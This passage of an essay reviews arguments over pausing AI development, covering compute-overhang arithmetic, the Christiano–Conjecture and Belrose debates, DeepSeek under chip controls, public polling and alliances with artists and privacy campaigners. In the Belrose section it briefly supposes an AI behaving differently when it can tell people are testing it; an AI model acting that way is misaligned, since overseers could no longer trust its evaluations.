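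- If the potential for progress grows at its own pace, for instance because the money available for hardware rises by a certain amount each year, then pushing ahead now means slower growth later. Powerful AI would arrive at the same time, but people would spend longer with informative systems that aren't yet catastrophic.

She found all of these plausible and "also plausibly wrong". She knew of no decisive analysis of any of them and didn't attempt one.

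### A worked example

Much of the disagreement is about how much progress would continue during a pause. Suppose that each year the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as productive. "Effective compute", which combines the two, then grows 15-fold a year.

Suppose that a government stops labs from training anything larger for one year, and that a fraction f of the usual growth, measured in logarithms, continues in the background. If f is 0.5, effective compute grows by a factor of the square root of 15. When the pause ends, labs immediately use everything that has built up, then continue at the old rate. Effective compute jumps by a factor of 15 to the power f, and AI ends up 1 − f years behind where it would have been.

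| Share of growth that continues (f) | Jump when the pause ends | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 12 months |
| 0.25 | 2.0× | 9 months |
| 0.5 | 3.9× | 6 months |
| 0.75 | 7.6× | 3 months |
| 1 | 15× | None |

Even in the worst row, AI arrives no earlier than it would have without the pause. A pause could make dangerous AI arrive earlier only if it sped something up, for example by making researchers look harder for better algorithms.

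A value of about 0.5 for f is reasonable if spending on training stays flat but chips and algorithms improve as usual. By one estimate, the computing power a buyer gets per dollar doubles every two and a half years, or grows about 1.3-fold a year. Multiplied by the threefold gain from algorithms, this gives about a fourfold gain during the pause. If the pause also leads investors to cut spending on chips and research, so that only half of this growth happens (again in logarithms), the jump shrinks to about twofold and the net delay rises to nine months. If labs keep building data centres at the old rate while they wait, f is close to 1 and the pause gains almost no time.

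The risk from a jump also depends on how close AI already is to being dangerous. If dangerous AI is several years of progress away, a fourfold jump happens among systems that are still fairly safe. Progress through the last few years before the danger then happens at the normal pace, six months later than it otherwise would. But if dangerous AI is only three months of progress away when the pause begins, the first big training run afterward would go past the danger point. People would have gained nine months but lost the three months in which they could have watched AI systems approach that point.

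An overhang is therefore most dangerous when a pause comes late. This is a problem for people who want to save the slowdown for later, when extra research time is most valuable, because a sudden end to the pause would also do the most harm then. A late pause has to end gradually, or only once somebody has shown that the next systems are safe.

### Christiano and Conjecture

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, applied the idea of an overhang to useful methods as well as chips. From 2017 to 2020 he worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, and some people in AI safety thought it had sped up the field. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) replied that if researchers had avoided it, people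 would have underestimated AI systems for longer, and progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant estimated that ChatGPT alone had done as much for capabilities research as about $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Another replied that ChatGPT impressed people so much because language models could already do much more than they thought, and that they would have found this out eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

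Three weeks after Christiano's post, Conjecture, an alignment company in London, published a reply, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). Conjecture argued that no clear line separates removing an overhang from discovering new capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning step by step. For a few years hardly anyone knew about this trick except a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. Once it became public, labs began training models to reason this way, and the models became significantly more capable. Conjecture thought the trick's obscurity had slowed progress considerably.

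The company also thought it was reckless to extract everything from current systems as soon as possible, because nobody could tell in advance which capabilities would be safe in which model. It wanted a much higher standard of evidence for any argument that advancing capabilities helps safety, because people already gain money and prestige by finding such arguments. That incentive is a fair reason for suspicion, but it isn't evidence of how large the overhang effect is.

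Conjecture illustrated its case with a graph in which a small early gain brings catastrophe much closer. A commenter objected that the "small" gain in the graph was worth a third to a half of the time left, and wished the company had written equations and used real numbers.

Christiano thought it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring powerful AI forward by only half a year, since it takes time to expand investment, train people and build products. He also thought that time just before AI becomes dangerous was much more valuable than time now, a view that had also come up in the comments on Grace's essay. If later time is worth twice as much, losing a year now and getting half a year back later breaks even.

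The same arithmetic works in reverse for a pause. If a pause adds one year now and takes away f years later, and a later year is worth v times as much as a present one, the net gain is 1 − fv. With f at 0.5 and v at 2, the gain is zero. Christiano thought most of the safety community's work in early 2023 was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to catastrophe, though he expected the average difference to be smaller. If v were 10, a pause would do harm whenever f was above 0.1, meaning that more than a tenth of normal growth continued.

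But this applies only if the time lost is the valuable time near the end. In the worked example, labs skip the levels that come right after the pause. If those levels are far from dangerous, the lost time is worth little more than the time gained, and the pause is still a net benefit.

A researcher at Grace's organisation also had some very preliminary data on whether fast progress now leads to slower progress later. In AI and other technologies, a large advance didn't seem to affect the rate of progress afterwards. If that is right, a slowdown wouldn't lead to much catching up either. But the researcher had little data, had done no rigorous statistics, and still thought Christiano was probably right.

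The two sides were closer than their posts suggested. Christiano thought faster progress had probably stopped being beneficial around GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and was harmful by 2023, though less harmful than it would be without the overhang effect. Conjecture agreed, but put the turning point at GPT-2, a year earlier. Christiano also admitted that he might later decide he had been wrong, and that really good safety work had started only once there were systems in which people could study the risks.

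### Does safety research need new models?

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire*, written for an EA Forum debate in September 2023, made a more forceful case against a pause. Belrose was a researcher at EleutherAI, the collective that lc had once tried to persuade. She argued that nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so researchers need to watch how an AI behaves, correct it and try again. A pause would force them to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align pretty well.

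Belrose claimed that the years before GPT-3 had already shown how alignment research would go during a pause. Researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and they spent their time on theory, philosophical arguments on LessWrong and occasional experiments with toy systems. She considered this work useless at best and possibly harmful, since it spread misleading ideas. MIRI, which had led the theoretical work, had admitted that its efforts had failed. She expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false speculations would become orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

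Her history leaves out an important exception. RLHF, which she gives as an example of the great strides alignment research had made, came largely from the period she called a pause. Christiano had worked on it from 2017, and his team was already building tools to apply it to language models while OpenAI was developing GPT-2. She could fairly answer that the team made progress by experimenting on the best models it could get, and that the method proved its worth on larger ones.

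Alignment research before 2020 is also only loosely comparable to a real pause, because the field was small and had no capable models. Researchers in a pause would keep every model already trained and could spend years working out how those models function. Belrose's argument is strongest for problems that appear only in more capable systems, such as an AI behaving differently when it can tell that people are testing it. It is weaker for unsolved problems that researchers have already found in existing models.

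Belrose thought a hardware overhang was likely because most proposals for a pause did not restrict chip research. She estimated that computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty, and all the added computing power would become available for training as soon as the pause ended. She thought lifting the pause in stages would help, but she doubted that governments would manage it carefully, and the compute developers could legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause.

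In the worked example, effective compute grows 15-fold in an ordinary year, so a 16-fold jump is only about a year of normal progress. A ten-year pause would still have gained about nine years if only chips had improved. If algorithms had also improved threefold a year, the pause would have gained about five years, but the jump at the end would have been nearly a millionfold. Each extra year of pause adds the same amount to the time gained but multiplies the size of the jump. A long pause that ends all at once is therefore much worse than a short one, even though it gains more time.

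One commenter replied that Belrose had attacked a straw man. The commenter wasn't calling for a pause at that point, and thought one would be useful only if governments used it to set up rules that would reduce the risk afterwards. If those rules limited how quickly labs could scale up again, much of the jump would disappear. Belrose would probably have said that this would be hard for governments to do.

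### Have other technologies jumped?

If overhangs are common, there should be examples outside AI. Many technologies depend on one crucial input, as vehicles depend on engines and large structures on steel. Sometimes the technology stops progressing while the input keeps improving. Heninger asked whether there were cases where the technology then advanced rapidly to catch up, and summarised his answer as "No."

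He looked through hundreds of graphs that showed nothing like an overhang and published the few that somewhat resembled one. Land speed records partly fit the pattern, but the catch-up didn't last, and few people put much effort into setting records. The US navy may have grown this way between the world wars, though no other great power's navy did. A navy's size depends mostly on how threatened a country feels and how much it spends, so this is weak evidence about technology.

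Some readers thought he had misread his own examples. One pointed to nuclear power, where engineers have developed several generations of better reactors that countries have mostly not built. The reader expected some catching up if governments suddenly allowed them. These unbuilt designs are an overhang, but they have not yet led to a jump.

A comment on the post suggested a more basic difference. Progress in many technologies depends mainly on research into the technology itself, so nothing accumulates when people stop working on it. With AI, the main limit may be compute, which will get cheaper whether or not labs pause, because people want chips for other things. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the historical search. The search does show that jumps don't normally follow pauses, so anyone who predicts one for AI needs a reason why AI is different. Cheaper compute is such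 a reason, provided that its price would keep falling.

### Would a pause also slow the chips?

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an August 2023 essay, argues that we can't assume a pause would lead to a faster jump later, because it would also reduce demand for nearly everything that AI progress needs. Companies would invest less in designing chips and building factories, labs would spend less on research and on the software that supports large training runs, and fewer people would enter the field. Many of these things also have to happen in sequence, so a lab couldn't catch up on five years of them within a few months of the pause ending.

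The essay describes overhang as a second-order effect of stopping large training runs. The first-order effect is slower AI progress. Second-order effects are usually smaller than first-order ones, so the essay puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks this one is larger. The essay also sets a demanding test for the claim that a pause leaves safety researchers with less time near the end. If they would have had about two years with nearly dangerous models without a pause, they would lose much of that time only if labs used up the whole overhang within months, or a year at most.

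Commenters thought this underestimated how much progress would continue during a pause. One calculated the effect of a three-year pause in which Nvidia released three new generations of graphics cards, each four times as powerful as the last. A given budget would then buy 64 times as much compute. If algorithms improved at the same rate, a training run could use 4,096 times as much effective compute, and if labs were also willing to double their spending each year, the increase would be about 32,000-fold.

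This calculation assumes its conclusion, because the commenter has spending on the largest runs still doubling each year during the pause, down from what the commenter believed was a tripling, while chips and algorithms improve at full speed. On these figures, a three-year pause would leave AI only about four months behind where it would otherwise have been. The chip estimate is also very high, since the two cards the commenter compared came out about two years apart. At Belrose's rate, three years would multiply computing power per dollar by 2.3 instead of 64.

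The commenter's other point is harder to answer. Brundage had pointed out that the chip industry has customers besides AI labs, and companies would still want chips to run existing AI models even if nobody trained larger ones. Another reader agreed that a pause in all AI research would remove most of the overhang, but thought the most anyone could hope for was a limit on the largest training runs, which would leave about 90 per cent of the problem. Such a limit might also let newer companies catch up with the leading labs while those labs waited.

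A later LessWrong post called the overhang argument almost indefensible now that AI had "wildly accelerated chip manufacture", and a reader added that companies were restarting nuclear power plants to supply data centres. This supports the view that chip production responds to what AI companies expect to need. But many of those chips run models that people already use, and a limit on training wouldn't stop that business. As it grew, labs would have more hardware that they could switch to training when the limit ended.

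*Cruxes for overhang*, another post by Grace's colleagues, gives two conditions for a jump. Somebody has to evade or suddenly reverse the restriction, and progress has to be able to catch up to where it would have been without the restriction. The second condition probably holds only in part, because labs learn from each training run. A very large run goes better if the lab did a run a tenth of the size a year earlier.

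Governments have some control over the first condition. They could raise a ceiling on compute a little each year, or allow a large training run once the developer has passed certain safety tests, instead of setting a ceiling that expires on a fixed date. Some slowdowns, such as those caused by labs publishing fewer of their methods or by chips becoming more expensive, avoid the problem because no stock of unused compute builds up.

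### Do limits on compute produce better algorithms?

A limit on compute could also backfire by making algorithms improve faster than usual, a possibility the worked example leaves out. In the comments on Grace's essay, one participant offered what they called a very spicy guess. They weakly expected a ban on training runs costing more than $10 million to bring AGI slightly closer, because researchers would put their energy into better algorithms instead of larger models.

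A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* called this possibility an "efficiency overhang". The reader suspected that labs were ignoring big savings because using more compute was easier. One example was low-precision arithmetic, which saves time by using shorter numbers. If a limit forced labs to find such savings, and some of the new methods also worked at larger scales, AI could be more capable when the limit ended than it would have been without one. The reader still thought a limit would probably gain a moderate amount of time, because researchers can't change direction immediately.

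The reply was that labs already had every reason to look for better algorithms, and that some improvements appear only at larger scales. More recent research partly supports this. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, close to the threefold yearly gain in the worked example. Their range was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of between about 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. In January 2025, Dario Amodei guessed that the gain had reached about fourfold a year.

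Later in 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined the sources of these gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier estimate had put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. They tested individual innovations on small models and surveyed the literature, but could account for less than a 100-fold gain this way. Most of the remaining gain they could explain came from the transformer, the design behind modern language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the amount of compute.

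If this holds for future methods, a limit on compute would also slow the gains from better algorithms. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year. Replacing threefold with 1.5-fold in the worked example, with chips still improving 1.3-fold, lowers f to about 0.25 and makes the net delay nine months. But labs under a realistic limit would still train large models, so they would probably gain more than the small-model experiments suggest. And if they found a method that works best at large scale, much of its benefit would arrive all at once when the limit ended.

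US controls on selling advanced chips to China are the closest thing to a real test. Someone in the discussion of Grace's essay asked whether the controls would bring AGI closer in China. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3, a language model it had trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Like the A800, the H800 complied with the American rules by having slower connections between chips. DeepSeek's engineers wrote special code to work around those connections and did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, the kind of saving that the reader had accused labs of neglecting. The company estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments, so the run would have been legal under the imagined $10 million ban.

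The slow connections clearly shaped some of this work, but it is less clear that the controls made DeepSeek more efficient overall. Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly what one would expect, given how fast training costs had already been falling. He supported the controls and ran a competing company, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but earlier estimates of algorithmic progress also implied a steady fall in costs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. This suggests that he did not think the controls were helping the company.

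DeepSeek could also learn from foreign labs that were still building larger models. A worldwide limit would have stopped that work. DeepSeek then published its methods, so some of the efficiency gains that Chinese engineers made under a restriction were immediately available to American labs, which had many more chips and had never been restricted.

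## Whom would a slowdown have to persuade, and which allies should it accept?

A ceiling on compute that rises a little each year requires a government willing to write the rule, and voters and companies willing to tolerate it. Many of the people Grace argued with thought nobody could win that kind of support. In her summary, they believed that only an intellectual elite could appreciate the argument for AI risk, and that if professors on Twitter were hard to convince, the general public and foreign governments must be out of reach.

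Grace had found the opposite. She couldn't remember ever having trouble discussing AI risk with strangers. A make-up artist at Sephora ranted to her at length about the dangers of advanced AI, and a driver in Santiago agreed with her and showed her his copy of *Homo Deus*, Yuval Noah Harari's book about the future of humanity. She thought most people had never heard the argument. Many probably assume that somebody programmed modern AI systems, and might worry more if they knew that training adjusts a mass of random connections until the system works, and that the result is a mystery to its makers. She tentatively guessed that the immovable sceptics were mostly intellectuals close to the AI safety community, who had more status at stake in the argument.

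She also doubted that a slowdown needed everyone's agreement. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant AI lab leaders to treat the danger as a priority would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence for this.

Conversations with drivers are weak evidence, since drivers will often agree politely with a passenger who brings up the end of the world. A reader on the EA Forum had a "wildly different experience" and said friends and family thought the idea was crazy. Against the guess about ten leaders, one LessWrong commenter pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had clearly considered the matter already, and that their actions showed what they had concluded. Anyone who did convince them would then have to convince Meta, Mistral, Cohere and the next dozen companies hoping to replace OpenAI. Convincing a leader also doesn't end the race between companies.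 By 2026 the head of Anthropic was publicly asking for a slower pace, but he wanted his rivals to slow down too.

### What AI researchers believe

Grace's best evidence that people could accept the argument was AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. AI Impacts wrote to about 4,300 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences in the field, and 738 replied. The median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". On a separate question, about the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, the median was 10 per cent.

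Grace combined these two answers when she wrote that the median researcher gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance of extinction, but they don't form a range. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. The mismatch could have arisen because AI Impacts put each question to a different random group of fewer than 200 people, or because a specific story makes a disaster easier to imagine. The wording of the questions also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power.

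Other rounds gave similar results. In the 2016 survey, 352 of 1,634 researchers replied, and Scott Alexander described it on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, as a pretty good cross-section of mainstream opinion. The late 2023 round drew 2,778 replies, and the medians for the two questions were again 5 and 10 per cent. AI Impacts later complained that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the method, but accepted that its write-up of the 2022 round had been terse. The similar results across rounds make a fluke unlikely. But most of the researchers invited to each round didn't reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the future of AI.

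The field took the danger seriously but disagreed about whether to slow down, so the results are less helpful to a slowdown campaign than the headline figure suggests. In 2022, 69 per cent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. But when respondents to the 2023 survey were asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35 per cent chose a slower rate than the current one and about 38 per cent a faster one.

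Researchers who see a substantial chance that AI will cause extinction still work on it. One commenter suspected that most of them could not justify this even to themselves. The commenter recalled that when Nick Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, why he carried on, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet." Another reader thought the researchers might be rational, since someone who cares only about their own life might accept a risk of death for a chance at an extraordinary future. Either way, persuading researchers of the risk may not change what they do.

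### Is the public or the elite the obstacle?

In the longest exchange under Grace's essay, one commenter argued that the real obstacle was scientists and officials, most of whom thought the risk too speculative to outweigh the gains from rapid progress. The researchers in Grace's own survey considered good outcomes much more likely than bad ones. If the people in charge believed in the danger, the commenter reasoned, governments would be spending tens of billions of dollars on studying how AI models work inside, as they already did on chip subsidies. Leading researchers would be applying for safety jobs in huge numbers, and Elon Musk would have got further when he took his case to the government. The commenter also recalled that President Obama had asked his scientific advisers about Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and concluded that the threat wasn't immediate enough to need attention.

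Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, thought this overstated what was known. He believed nobody could say what officials and voters wanted from AI, and that the relationship between the two was changing too quickly for past behaviour to be a good guide. He had talked to Uber drivers and read a lot of Twitter and Reddit, which he called a terrible sample. He found many people who thought things were moving too fast, and many who feared that robots would kill everyone. Either group might support a broad slowdown.

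The sceptical commenter granted that the public was somewhat uneasy about AI but thought this unease was too weak to move governments, and that fear of an AI takeover was weaker still. The reply was that modest opposition had been enough to slow genetically modified crops and nuclear power.

A campaign's priorities depend on which of these two views is right. If officials ignore public fears that scientists consider confused, the campaign should first produce evidence that scientists can't dismiss. The sceptical commenter thought that being able to show people a real threat would help every solution, including giving up the technology. But if modest opposition is enough to restrain a new technology, waiting for that evidence could waste the years in which restraint is easiest. Modified crops are only limited evidence for the second view, because no government feared losing a war if it had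 fewer of them.

### What the polls say

Several participants wanted proper polling instead of evidence from Uber drivers, and one recommended Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had polled Americans on animal farming. The sceptical commenter wanted the questions to include counterarguments, because majority support for an expensive programme can collapse once the pollster mentions taxes. Another participant warned that most people hadn't thought much about extinction, so their answers would depend on the wording.

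The following year Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about a pause on AI research. It estimated that 51 per cent of the population would support one, 25 per cent would oppose it and 20 per cent were neutral. YouGov had found 58 to 61 per cent in favour and 19 to 23 per cent against. Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain the difference. Even in the less favourable poll, supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one.

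Later polls also found wide support for caution. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. An NBC News poll in early 2026 found that voters' overall opinion of AI was worse than their opinion of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The article argues that the safety movement should try to win over ordinary people.

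But Gallup's question combines safety with data security, and people can dislike AI without fearing extinction. Transformer also cites a 2025 poll by the organisation Seismic in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, below more immediate harms.

Voters may tell pollsters that AI should slow down but then vote based on petrol prices, so the sceptical commenter's point about weak sentiment has held up better than the polls first suggest. The difference between what people support and what they prioritise matters most when they can see what they would lose. One LessWrong reader pointed out that people were happy for governments to ban toxins they didn't want to use, but got angry about climate measures that made meat and flights more expensive, and would probably get angry if they lost their chatbots. A limit on training larger models could avoid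 some of that anger, because people would keep the models they already use.

Public opinion can still affect a government indirectly. In an interview on the gap between experts and the public, Wiblin's guest said that people's approval and trust have a "ripple effect" on policymakers' priorities. People can also approach politicians directly. *Our current big stupid*, a LessWrong post, criticises the community for not preparing for a time when a large share of the public agrees with it. It passes on advice from volunteers who write to politicians, answer every reply until they get a meeting, and then stay in touch about particular votes. The writer had sent only a few such letters and had not yet received a reply.

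### Andrew Critch's complaint

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley who had once worked at MIRI, thought the community's pessimism about outsiders was partly prejudice. Since about 2017 he had been telling his colleagues that ordinary people easily understood the danger that things smarter than us can outsmart us and cause us trouble. Yet he found working with people outside LessWrong "fraught to even suggest".

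Critch's example was his earlier post against the plan to have the first AGI forcibly stop everyone else from building one. In it, he had suggested that a demonstration of what AI could do might lead governments to act. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied with a comment that got 139 points. He asked why anyone would expect that of governments that hadn't even banned gain-of-function research. Critch wondered whether the community had discounted other people's judgement for so long that it had ended up planning more drastic actions than it needed to. Seizing control with an AGI looks more reasonable if nobody else can be relied on to act sensibly.

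One reader called Critch's charge a "hyperbolic and unfair accusation", because the whole field of AI governance rests on the idea that outsiders can recognise the risk and are worth working with. Another said that safety researchers in Berkeley respected governance work. These replies only partly answer Critch, since people can respect specialists who advise officials and still have no faith in voters. Wentworth's question was also fair, and the points it received don't show that readers despised outsiders.

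In a longer reply, another commenter accepted that the basic argument is simple but doubted that getting people to agree with it would help much. The commenter wrote that it is also remarkably easy to convince people that aliens visit Earth or that lottery tickets are worth buying, and that people who say they believe in AI risk may not really expect it, or may understand it so poorly that they make things worse. The main example was OpenAI, whose founders were worried about AI. Musk had argued that the best defence was to give AI to as many people as possible.

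OpenAI's founders were much closer to the AI safety community than any Uber driver, and they did more to speed up AI than the public ever has, so that example doesn't support trusting insiders over outsiders. It shows that worried people can do harm when they set out to build something, but not whether they can do much harm by obstructing AI development. Grace thought they mostly couldn't.

### Does obstruction need discernment?

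Grace tentatively expected that broad efforts to slow things near AI would slow AI too, even if people aimed them poorly. She disagreed with the objection that regulators would know little about advanced AI and make the wrong rules, or that a frightened public would demand useless ones. In her experience, bad government regulation usually slows many things at random. Speeding up a particular technology requires understanding it, she argued, but messing up a car, a country or a conversation takes much less understanding than making it run well. Her example was genetic engineering, which people held back without knowing how it works, just by disliking everything near it.

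One commenter found a tension between this and another part of the essay. Grace had denied being a Luddite, arguing that people can choose good technologies and leave out the terrible ones. But choosing requires discernment, and a public that dislikes everything related to AI would also hold back the medical systems she hoped for. She can resolve the tension by accepting those losses for the sake of safety, but that is harder for someone who wants narrow medical AI to replace AGI.

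Matthew Barnett's *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, published four days after Grace's essay, argues mostly against careless obstruction. That month, digital artists had staged a mass protest against AI-generated images on the website ArtStation, and some people were raising money to hire a lobbyist to press for stricter copyright rules. Barnett was sorry for artists who would lose income but thought nearly free, personalised entertainment would be hugely valuable. He was troubled that some of his friends agreed with him about this but wanted to ally with the artists anyway because it might slow AI down.

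He didn't mind someone saying that they also wanted delay, but for other reasons. He did object to helping the artists pass their own policies on the grounds that these were "better than nothing", which he thought was perhaps mildly dishonest and would backfire. AI development depends on compute, data and algorithms, and if a law blocks one of these, progress in the others continues. The law therefore changes what kind of AI people build as well as when, and some kinds may be easier to align than others.

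His example was a copyright law that allowed companies to train commercial models only on very permissively licensed material, such as works in the public domain. The resulting AI might sound like someone from more than 95 years ago. A more serious problem is that alignment researchers, who can usually get any data they need unless it is private, might lose that access, and nobody knows yet which data will matter.

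Barnett also thought that a bad law would be hard to replace, so a campaign should accept a poor rule only if it would never get another chance. He made an exception for people who expected very powerful AI within five years, for whom helping vaguely friendly groups pass poorly designed laws would be "desperate, but sensible". He himself expected more chances to pass regulation openly aimed at the risk of extinction, which he thought people would find quite natural to care about.

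### The replies to Barnett

Some readers supported him. One argued that the best hopes for alignment start with training a model to imitate people, because current language models pick up human values mainly this way. Broad limits on human-made data, the reader said, would make the imitation less reliable and might lose subtler parts of those values. The reader also thought it might be unfair to exclude so many people's work from the first powerful systems. Another reader feared that copyright rules would slow responsible projects in Western countries more than less responsible ones elsewhere.

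Critics most often accused Barnett of attacking a straw man. One reader didn't know of anybody who wanted to adopt the artists' whole agenda, as opposed to working with them for a particular purpose. Another, who had listened to the artists' demands, hadn't heard them call for an absolute ban on copyrighted training material, only for companies to ask permission or pay. Developers of music-making AI already tended to do this because record companies enforce their rights aggressively. Barnett conceded that he had been a bit vague, said he wasn't asking anyone to refuse to work with the artists, and changed the post's title back to include the word "Slightly".

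Other critics disputed the effect of the laws. One wrote that the clear direct effect of any strong restriction is to slow capabilities, while the effects on alignment are more speculative and probably weaker. The data most useful for alignment is people's feedback on a model's outputs, and the artists weren't lobbying about that. Another critic said that Barnett had to show that a restriction would hurt alignment research more than it hurt capabilities research, and that he had described no concrete scenario in which that happened.

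This is the right comparison, and the critics have the stronger argument about the law Barnett imagined, since capabilities researchers would lose vast amounts of text while alignment researchers would mostly keep their feedback data. But a model developed more slowly, on less human material, could still be more dangerous, which worried the reader who stressed imitation.

#### Three thresholds

One commenter compared the resources needed for three kinds of transformative AI to show how a restriction could help or hurt. The kind that needs the most comes from methods like today's, which lack some key ingredients and could reach AGI only by brute force, as evolution did. The commenter expected this kind to be unaligned whatever its makers intended. An AI built with all the right methods but no attempt at alignment would need the least. An aligned one would need more, because safeguards use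 resources, but probably less than brute force.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI by brute force needs 100 units of compute, an unaligned system built with good methods needs 10, and an aligned system needs 30. A limit of 50 units prevents AGI by brute force but allows the aligned system. A limit of 20 rules out the aligned system but still lets a careless developer with good methods build an unaligned one. A limit of 5 prevents all three and gives more time, but if the government then raises it slowly, it has to pass through the range between 10 and 30, where only the unaligned system is possible.

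This conflicts with the usual remedy for a hardware overhang, which is to lift a limit gradually. The commenter thought the overall conclusion was uncertain, and nobody knows where the thresholds are or whether they come in that order. A limit of 50 units also wouldn't stop a careless developer who needs only 10. Still, the example makes Barnett's warning more concrete. A stricter limit isn't always safer, and a coalition that cares only about strictness wouldn't notice when it isn't.

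#### What happened to the copyright campaign

The fight over training data has so far produced neither the slowdown some people hoped for nor the harm Barnett feared. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. In September Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over how it had obtained books, but it remained free to keep training. It announced $13 billion of new investment the same month. Other cases continue, and other courts may decide differently.

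### Would privacy campaigners help?

Commenters on Grace's essay had a similar argument about a different set of allies. One pointed out that campaigners for privacy, inclusion and digital democracy already opposed the direction of AI development and didn't need to hear arguments about extinction. Working with them might not be much harder than doing technical safety research.

The sceptical commenter from the exchange on public opinion replied that a movement gets what it asks for. The sceptic said that campaigners who think the risk of extinction is nonsense will demand rules like Europe's privacy laws, won't use their influence to stop a company from using $10 billion of graphics processors instead of $10 million, and might oppose measures against a disaster they don't believe in. The first commenter had met no campaigners like that, and thought that a privacy movement that took its own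 claims seriously would push to ban training on human-generated data. The sceptic answered that privacy campaigners had never tried to ban computers, and that companies could still train dangerous systems on data made by other AIs or handed over by users who accept a website's terms.

Someone who had campaigned for privacy in the 1990s, and had followed the field ever since, then said that the movement had failed to stop large companies and governments from collecting everyone's data, but had done better at limiting what they may do with it. Laws in Europe and California had come to include its demands for fairness and transparency, which had also led researchers to work on those problems.

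That record mostly supports the sceptic. If privacy campaigners have done more to restrict how companies use data than to stop them from gathering it, they will probably also do more to restrict how companies use AI than to stop them from building it. They would be useful allies in seeking a rule that requires companies to explain or test their systems, but less useful in seeking a limit on compute.

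Several people in Barnett's thread recommended looking for such shared interests. One thought a successful alliance would push for what both groups wanted rather than adopt whatever the other group proposed. Another thought safety people would be lucky to have any say and should expect to compromise with the other groups involved. This commenter considered technology enthusiasts, the community's usual friends, more dangerous allies than bureaucrats or artists, and thought someone who has already lost their livelihood to AI may find it easier to see it as a threat to everyone.

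One reader considered three laws that the artists were likely to support: a requirement to label AI-made content, the loss of copyright protection for AI-made images, and a rule that companies can train on creators' work only if the creators opt in. The reader thought labels were slightly good for safety and was undecided about the other two. Judging each law separately seems a better way to choose allies than asking whether neo-Luddites in general are friends, because the same group can be right about one law and wrong about another.

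### What alliances do to honest reasoning

The LessWrong reviewer who wanted a strong presumption against stopping any technology admired Grace's essay but was uneasy about what followed it. Many more people were now trying to slow AI down, and much of their campaigning struck the reviewer as rhetorical. The arguments that won support were about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and damage to traditional relationships. The reviewer thought anyone who accepted those arguments should also oppose a huge share of all technology. Still, the reviewer was tempted to join people who cared little about extinction, because that would be an easy way to win support. The reviewer thought such alliances were probably right, but that it is hard to belong to one without confusing your allies' beliefs with your own.

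Unlike Barnett's objection, this one applies even when the allies' law is good. A campaigner who repeats a weak argument because it works may come to believe it, and a community that does this for years becomes worse at noticing when it is wrong. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett later claimed that something like this had happened. He had come to disagree with most effective altruists about whether to slow AI, and complained that slowing it had become a "sacred" value that united them more strongly than their other principles. He was part of this dispute, and a strong reaction to his views doesn't prove that people had stopped thinking. But by Grace's account, the same community had refused to consider slowdown at all in 2022.

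By spring 2026 the argument was about a real movement. Alex McCoy, who builds support on the left for a campaign group called Humans First, told Transformer that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would draw far larger crowds than warnings of extinction. He thought these problems all arose because a few billionaires were gathering enormous power with nobody to restrain them. The commentator Anton Leicht feared an "omnicause" that would get everybody's concerns into law except extinction. He thought the safety community's best assets were its credibility as a source of expertise and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could lose both.

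One hiring decision shows the risk to credibility. The Center for AI Safety appointed the broadcaster John Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words. Leicht's fear of being squeezed out is harder to assess, because extinction was already at the bottom of the public's list and had no place in a coalition to lose. In February 2026 Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders, who focuses mostly on the power of billionaires, so even MIRI had begun to look for allies with other concerns.

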